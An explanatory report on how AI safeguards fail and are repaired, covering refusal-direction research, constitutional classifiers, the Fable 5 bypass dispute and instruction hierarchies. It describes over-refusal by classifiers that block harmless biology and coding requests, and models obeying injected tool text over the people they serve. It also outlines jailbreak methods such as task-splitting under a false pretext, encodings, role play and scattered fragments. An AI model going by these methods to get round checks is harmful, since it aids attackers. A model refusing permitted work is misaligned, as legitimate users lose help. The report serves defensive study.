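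Five turns is too short for the dilution that weakens safeguards in very long chats, so the approach probably worked because it was gradual. By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had similarly shown that extended questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

The elevenfold range, from 8% to 88%, shows that the best developer's protections worked far better than the worst's, but not whether its models refused more reliably or had stronger filters around them. Even 8% is not low enough to stop a patient attacker. If each new conversation had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in nine conversations. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

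#### The hacking campaign of 2025

In the best-known case from real use, attackers split up the task and lied about its purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers gave Claude small technical tasks that looked harmless without the wider context, and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each attack.

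The attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, closed the accounts and notified those affected. Monitoring detected the activity after Claude's refusals had failed to prevent it, but too late for some victims. Claude also hampered the attackers by exaggerating what it had found. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

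The basic account is credible, because a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing failure of its own safeguards. The estimate of how much the AI did is harder to check, because only Anthropic had the logs, and outside security researchers complained that it had published few technical details. It's also unclear from the case which disguise mattered more. Someone with the logs could find out by rerunning the tasks on the same model, once without the cover story and once with the parts joined together.

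The pretext was a good choice because real security testers do much of what attackers do. The difference is that testers have the system owner's permission, which doesn't appear in the individual tasks. A safeguard against splitting an attack into smaller tasks therefore has to judge those tasks together. It can look at the full conversation, as OpenAI's safety summaries do for signs of distress, or at everything one account has done. Both require the company to keep and inspect more of what its users write, and no company can see what the same person asks elsewhere.

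### Why refusal can fail as a whole

Many unrelated tricks defeat the same model. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that these tricks often work by weakening a single internal signal.

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the internal state *h*. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" by averaging the states for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

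*r* = mean(*h* for harmful requests) − mean(*h* for harmless requests).

The further a state lies along *r*, the more likely the model is to refuse. Earlier researchers had shown that adding *r* to the state makes a model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Later work found several features involved in refusal. But when Coalson and Hong removed one direction from each of four models, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply in all four, so any other refusal features in those models did not make up for the loss.

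They then measured this signal under six kinds of jailbreak. All six weakened it, by up to 83%. Suppose a model refuses when the signal is above 5, and a plain harmful request produces a 10. A disguise that removes 83% of the signal leaves 1.7, and the model answers. Whether the disguise is a story, a persuasive argument or a strange format doesn't matter much, as long as it lowers the signal.

Engineers would call a model fail-open if it complies when it fails to recognize a harmful request, like a gas valve that stays open when its sensor breaks. Safety training rewards a model for refusing, regardless of how it produces the refusal. A single signal that works on the training examples earns the full reward, so there is no particular reason for backups to develop.

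### The fail-closed remedy

In February 2026, Coalson and Hong proposed a way to train backups deliberately. Their method goes through ten rounds. In each one, it

1. finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing,
2. blocks that direction and all those found in earlier rounds, and
3. trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway.

With the old routes blocked, the model has to find a new one. The training minimises

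−log *P*(refusal | harmful request, old directions blocked) + *λ* · *D*,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model on harmless requests. The second term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything, and *λ* sets how much that counts.

Like layers of safeguards around a model, these separate pathways to refusal add protection only if the same disguise does not suppress them all.

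Coalson and Hong tested the method on five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using the six jailbreaks on up to 200 harmful requests. They compared it with four other training defences. The strongest of these, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal states to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist. These are averages over the five models:

| | No defence | Latent adversarial training | Fail-closed training |
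|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 28.4% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary harmless requests answered | 98.4% | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful answered | 92.4% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

Both defences blocked most attacks, and the small difference between them could be due to chance (*p* = 0.051). Fail-closed training had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, because models trained this way refused fewer of them. But they still refused more harmless requests than before. The older Llama2-7B answered only 46% of the harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 72%. The test included just 50 such requests, so the figure for any one model is rough.

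Against persuasive rewording, the fail-closed models gave harmful answers at most 0.3% of the time. But the undefended models did so only 2.2% to 7.5% of the time, which fits the suspicion that persuasion works mainly on borderline requests. The fail-closed models had a more impressive result against an attack in which another AI system keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds. None of them gave harmful answers more than 4.0% of the time, while each of the rival defences had at least one model that did so 17.5% of the time or more.

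#### Are the pathways independent?

To check whether a fail-closed Llama3-8B had real backups, Coalson and Hong removed its directions one after another. With all ten gone, the model still gave harmful answers only 1% of the time. In a comparison model, where each round of training had blocked only the newest direction, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. So the difference comes from blocking the earlier directions too. The jailbreaks weakened the first five directions unevenly, by 10% to 58%, and none suppressed all five.

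But the other five directions were barely active on any request, and a model that still refuses with all ten removed must be refusing by some other means. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may produce mechanisms too complicated for a single direction to capture. Backup mechanisms evidently exist, but nobody has identified all of them, so it is hard to predict what would defeat them.

The fail-closed model with the worst result, Gemma2-9B, gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests under an attack that disguises the form of the text. That was far below the undefended model's 82.0%, but two of the rival defences brought the rate to zero. A possible explanation is that the model has to recognise the harm before that recognition can lead to a refusal. If the disguise prevents recognition, it doesn't matter how many routes lead from recognition to refusal. Chua and colleagues' measurements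 fit this, since disguising a request as computer code weakened the harm signal along with the refusal signal. But the explanation is not established, and the same attack succeeded at most 3.0% of the time on the other four fail-closed models.

If it is right, backups should help most when a model recognises the harm but a competing reason leads it to comply. They should help least when a task is split into harmless-looking parts, because no single part need contain anything the model would recognise as harmful. None of the six jailbreaks split a task this way, so the 1.6% figure is weak evidence about a campaign like the one Anthropic disclosed. The experiment also used fairly small models without the reasoning of current commercial ones.

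### Could a model verify a user's purpose?

Kevin Walsh of GAO told an interviewer that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology", FedScoop reports. I doubt that even more intelligent models could do it from a statement anyone can make, because an honest nurse and an impostor can type exactly the same sentence. The safeguard relies on what Brinsa calls "a signal the attacker writes".

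Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. When a user states a purpose, the odds that the user is malicious change like this:

new odds = old odds × (share of malicious users who make the claim ÷ share of honest users who make it).

Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question is malicious, and that 20% of both the malicious and the honest ones mention a professional reason. Mentioning one is then no evidence of whether someone is malicious. If the model becomes more helpful to anyone who gives a professional reason, malicious users will learn to give one every time. They will then be five times as likely as honest users to give one, and about one in 200 people who do so will be malicious, so a professional reason becomes weak evidence of malice.

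A claim is informative only if it is harder for a liar to make than for an honest user. If 20% of honest users hold some credential and only 0.2% of malicious users can obtain or fake it, the odds that a user who presents it is malicious fall a hundredfold. Such evidence generally has to come from outside the conversation, such as from an identity check or an account that an employer controls. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Their purpose was genuine, and an arrangement with their agency could have proved it, but nothing they typed could have.

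Credentials establish who someone is but not what they intend, and people steal accounts. Requiring them also excludes students, amateurs and anyone else without an institution, many of whom have good reasons to ask.

A more capable model could still make lying harder. It could ask follow-up questions and notice when a supposed expert's answers are inconsistent. It could also ask for evidence when the stated purpose would leave some. For example, a security tester should have written permission from the system's owner, and someone can contact the owner to check. This would have made the cover story in the 2025 campaign harder to maintain. But a liar can use an AI model to prepare consistent answers, so the advantage may not last for purposes that leave no evidence.

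A developer can also avoid the question by deciding how much depends on the answer. Let *m* be the chance that the user is malicious, *B* the benefit of answering an honest user and *H* the harm of answering a malicious one. Answering is worthwhile on balance if

(1 − *m*) · *B* > *m* · *H*.

With *m* at one in 1,000, the model should answer as long as the harm, *H*, is less than 999 times the benefit. A question about a safe dose of a painkiller easily passes. A request for a plan to kill many people fails under any plausible value of *m*, so inventing a purpose for it should not help an attacker. However, the rule depends on the estimate of *H*, and an attacker can keep that estimate low for each request by dividing the task into a series of them.

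## How well have separate classifiers held up in service?

A separate classifier that reads the request or the answer can block harmful content even when a cover story has led the model to answer. The classifier isn't trained to be helpful, so a cover story should be less likely to work on it. But it can miss harm in an unfamiliar form and block many harmless requests. Much of the public evidence on both problems comes from Anthropic, which has published its designs and test results. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw a model after outside researchers got past the model's safeguards.

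### From written rules to a threshold

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method that Anthropic has since built on. It starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The developer turns these rules into a classifier in five steps:

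1. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category in the constitution, so each example comes with a label.
2. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
4. Engineers add harmless requests that contractors have written.
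5. They fine-tune language models on the whole collection to estimate whether a text is harmful.

When a new danger appears, the developer can amend the rules and generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks. But real users may not write like the model that produced the examples, and this distribution shift can make the classifier less accurate.

Anthropic's 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the request. The other read the answer as it appeared and estimated, after each token, the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens with the label *y* (harmful or harmless), its training minimised

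*λ* · (loss from predicting the text) + Σ loss(*y*, *p*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the estimate after *k* tokens and the sum runs from 1 to *T*. The classifier thus learned to recognise a harmful answer early. This matters because it can stop an answer but can't take back what the user has already read.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of blocking thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the share of harmless requests refused by at most 0.5 percentage points in long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. These limits also restricted how many attacks the classifiers could catch.

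Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false-positive rate affects many people. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is harmful. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 harmless requests blocked, more than ten for each harmful request blocked. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a company that suspended accounts after one block would mostly punish innocent people.

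### The first version and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give.

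In one apparent classifier failure, the classifier had flagged the answer, but a fault in the surrounding software released up to 128 more tokens afterwards. A classifier's usefulness therefore also depends on how quickly the system acts on its decisions.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was too few to rule out chance. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues noted that false positives rose more for chemistry questions, so the average understates the increase for chemists.

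In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The successful methods included encodings, role play and replacing telltale words with innocent ones.

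The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in service it could have investigated repeat offenders and repaired weaknesses. Even so, the result shows why the 4.4% figure was a poor guide to the danger. It is an average over prepared prompts, but an attacker needs only one method that works and can then share it.

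### What the 2026 successor changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced the remaining failures to two kinds of disguised request. Attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless text to get it past the input classifier. They also had the model answer in terms that looked innocent without the request, which the output classifier could not see. Both methods worked because each classifier examined only half of the exchange.

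The remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more computation than the old pair, so the researchers added a first stage that uses less. It reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the new classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there adds some computation but doesn't block the user.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the main model's internal activations. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two scores:

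final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than the scores of two external classifiers did with each other. The probe and external classifier stages are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes than two external classifiers would be.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed how the probe learns from unfinished answers. Suppose two answers share a harmless introduction and only one later becomes harmful. If every token counts equally, training pushes the probe's score for the introduction towards 50%. They instead gave each token a weight proportional to exp(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the probe's smoothed score at that token and *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that look harmless then count for little, so the probe can give the introduction a low score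 and still learn to raise its score when the answer becomes harmful.

Paid testers attacked each design, trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They also measured how often each design would refuse real requests.

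| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final design were only as robust as the two-stage design before it, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. If it were only as robust as the oldest design, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

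Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Paid testers had also failed to find a universal jailbreak against the two-stage design that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme finds no such jailbreak, that is therefore only weak evidence about what the best attackers can do.

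Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Such a model would be much less useful to an attacker who needs many correct steps in a row, though the gap between the two results suggests that a better-disguised attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

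### Fable 5 and its safety margin

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Fable's safety therefore depended heavily on its safeguards, especially classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

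Cybersecurity misuse is hard to police because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic later published the four categories its classifiers are meant to separate.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing a way to exploit a flaw | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
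| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic calls the blocked part of the low-risk and benign categories the safety margin. Suppose that dangerous requests score at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A disguise that lowers a request's score from 0.85 to 0.75 would get it past a threshold of 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would still catch it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Anthropic made Fable's margin larger than that of any earlier model. A margin helps most against disguises that lower the score a little. A disguise that hides the harm completely can get a request below any threshold that leaves the product usable.

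Tests before the release were encouraging, though some attacks succeeded. SC Media reports that participants in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak, but did find two that worked only on particular tasks. In Anthropic's automated test of mostly simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

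The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on the day of the release that his colleagues had obtained malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak.

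Anthropic had also hidden one safeguard from users, a restriction on requests about developing advanced language models. After complaints, it apologised and made the restriction visible. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined these classifiers. Secrecy can reduce errors in this way, but users then can't tell that a safeguard has affected their answer, or report its mistakes.

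### The bypass and the withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were testing Fable that week and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the problem to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

The following day, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed permission to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, less than four days after the launch.

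Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company received. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix the flaw or take the model down.

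#### The government's concern

Officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One official told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because those models did not surpass the standard Mythos had set. A safeguard failure that would be tolerable on a weaker model could therefore be unacceptable on Fable. The officials' concern was harder to dismiss because Anthropic itself had presented the underlying model as too dangerous to release without strong safeguards.

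They also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the bypass as an isolated problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

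#### Anthropic's defence

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws. The company had said at launch that complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It planned to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive, and to detect abuse quickly by keeping customers' data for 30 days. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

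Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

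Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Her judgement adds some outside support, although Anthropic chose to consult her.

#### How much the bypass proved

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the method was harmless, because a method that works on an easy task may also work on a harder one. A better test would use the same method on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. If the method failed on all of them, Anthropic's description of the bypass as narrow would be much more convincing.

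The British institute's result seems more worrying than Amazon's, because its testers obtained some steps of deliberately malicious tasks. But SiliconANGLE found no clear evidence that this result prompted the government's order. On the public evidence, the officials' concern about Fable's safeguards was reasonable, but the Amazon report alone was a weak basis for withdrawing both models.

### The repair and the return

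Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks in talks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable in place, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model might give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The company also said that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong".

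The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the new classifier would handle variations designed to avoid it. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This increase in false positives suggests that at least part of the improvement came from the classifier becoming stricter about code in general, rather than better at recognising the technique.

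### Which class of failure was it?

The bypass counts as a safeguard failure even if it was harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that the technique reached behaviour its safeguards normally block as part of the safety margin. The exploit demonstration may have gone beyond that margin, because the categories Anthropic published in July put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable should block. Anthropic nevertheless called the work in Amazon's report routine and defensive.

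A capability gain probably did not cause the failure, although Fable's hacking ability caused the alarm. Anthropic says even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration, so the same safeguard would probably fail around a weaker model too. There is also no sign that fine-tuning or a mistaken update was involved.

The most likely class is a disguised request, in which a defensive purpose made a restricted task look acceptable. If the classifier would have blocked a plain request for the same output, the way the researchers asked was at least part of the cause. But if Moussouris is right that they asked only what defenders normally ask, there may have been no disguise. In that case, the classifier had a gap in its coverage, which falls outside the five classes. The cause is therefore "potential" rather than "known".

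### A scale for severity

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The score depends on four criteria:

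- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

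Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if the result seems too low, for instance because no repair is available, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

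By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also rate CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it was. That seems right for the outputs in the report, but the rule depends too much on which task the tester chose to demonstrate. A cautious researcher might prove that a method works on a harmless example and stop there. If assessors then score it zero for capability gain, they may never check whether it also works on dangerous tasks. They should at least try it on several harder tasks before scoring it.

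Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools also means that one company's weak safeguards can make another's failures look less serious. A jailbreak that unlocks a dangerous ability adds little if attackers can already get that ability from another widely available model. This measure is reasonable for deciding what to repair first, but the total danger may still have grown, and no single company's score would show that increase.

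### Fable's classifiers since July

The public record since Fable's return is mixed, and much of it still comes from Anthropic. At the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for the model. It has disputed a separate researcher's claim to have broken Fable's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It pointed out that overcoming the model's own refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers. A review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content, but a review can find only the misuse its methods can recognise.

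A newer method has found some misuse that other methods missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether a conversation is safe immediately after each answer. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, which may also miss harmful conversations.

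Since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is evidence of a gap in its monitoring. The classifiers that block requests to Fable may not have failed, since they cover only a few subjects. Anthropic has used the findings to improve its other classifiers.

#### Loosening the biology classifier

Fable's biology classifier blocked harmless questions as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that Fable could help someone develop a biological weapon. As a result, people who asked about symptoms or laboratory results often got an answer from a weaker model.

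The false-positive calculation helps explain this choice. Suppose a stricter threshold raises the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99%, but doubles the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. Among a million requests, it stops four more harmful requests and about 10,000 more harmless ones, or 2,500 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. This would not be worthwhile if the harmful requests concerned petty vandalism, but it could be if one of them might lead to an epidemic. A false positive also inconveniences the user less when they get the weaker model's answer instead of an outright refusal.

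On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, Fable passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for much professional research. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with looser biology safeguards.

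In the example of a million requests, an 85% reduction would cut the number blocked from about 10,100 to 1,500. Even if the new classifier still caught all 95 harmful requests, it would block about 15 harmless ones for each harmful one. A reduction of this size can come from telling harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, which need not reduce safety, or from a decision to allow more, which can let some harmful requests through, or from both. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give a detection rate for either version in its announcement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change made Fable less safe.

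## Why do system prompts fail, and how do developers' own changes break safeguards?

A system prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas a classifier can block an answer the model has already written. The system prompt is also the easiest safeguard to change, because one edit takes effect in every conversation without new training. Developers have used such edits to fix faults overnight, but have also introduced faults this way.

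### Why a model can ignore its system prompt

The model reads its system prompt, the user's messages, and any web pages or emails as one continuous text. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to prioritize the system prompt. But no separate mechanism enforces that priority, so later text can override a rule in the system prompt.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. An attacker would type a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because they only predict the next token. Labelling outside text as data, or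 training a model to distrust it, makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

A strict boundary would also be hard to define. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same text can be data in one context and an instruction in another. Suppose an email contains a request for details of a project. If the user wants a summary of the email, the assistant only has to report the request. If the user wants the assistant to deal with the email, the request becomes an instruction to act on, and an assistant that ignored every instruction in an email could not do the task. The request may also conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details.

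Even when a user's request clearly conflicts with a rule in the system prompt, the model can follow the request. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give the request more weight than the rule. This is a form of competing objectives, since training also rewarded the model for helping users.

### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of instructions. In OpenAI's current version, system messages come first, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's, then text from tools such as a search engine. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule mathematically. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers and *C*ᵢ the set of answers that the *i*-th source would accept.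 Going down the ranking,

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any answer satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system prompt requires English, the user wants fewer than 50 words, and a web page contains an instruction to answer in French. The model should answer in English in fewer than 50 words and ignore the web page's instruction, because it conflicts with the system prompt.

Taken literally, this rule gives outside text too much authority. If the web page contained an instruction to recommend a certain shop, the rule would allow the model to follow it, because a short English answer could include the recommendation. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) therefore uses a stricter rule in its tests, under which text from a tool has no authority to add instructions.

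Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on the hierarchy in three steps:

1. They prepared simple tasks, each with a high-priority rule (for instance, never to reveal a certain PIN) and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it.
2. During training, an attacking model without safeguards wrote a conflicting message, tried it on GPT-5-Mini and revised it several times.
3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final message several times, the program scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the obedient ones more likely.

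They used programs as judges because models in training can learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) also reports that when a system prompt and a user conflict, AI judges tend to prefer the answer that obeys the user. On one set of such conflicts, most did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used these judges to reward a model could teach it to put the user above the system prompt, the reverse of the intended hierarchy.

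The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the researchers put a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training included tasks that punish needless refusals, and leaving these out made the model slightly more robust, at 95.7%. A developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen that model, but it was the worse product because its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was only 61%, compared with 77% for the model trained on everything.

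A stricter system prompt can mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose a new safety rule raises a model's refusal rate from 80% to 90% on harmful requests, but also from 5% to 11% on harmless ones. The model is more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) concludes that system prompts mostly have this effect.

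### How well the ranking holds

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked for something that the system prompt prohibited. In the others, text from a tool contained an instruction that the user had not given. The table shows how often the higher-ranking source prevailed.

| Model | System prompt over user | User over text from tools |
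|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models had nearly perfect scores, so a learned ranking can handle ordinary conflicts well. But Grok's results show that a model can defend its system prompt well and still follow instructions from a web page. A business that tested only whether customers could persuade its assistant to break the rules would miss this weakness.

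How often models obeyed the system prompt depended heavily on its wording. On a matched set of conflicts between system prompt and user, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time, and 93.2% of the time when the prompt added clauses against attempts to override it. They obeyed broad prohibitions less often than narrow ones. A ban on one particular tool was followed 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%.

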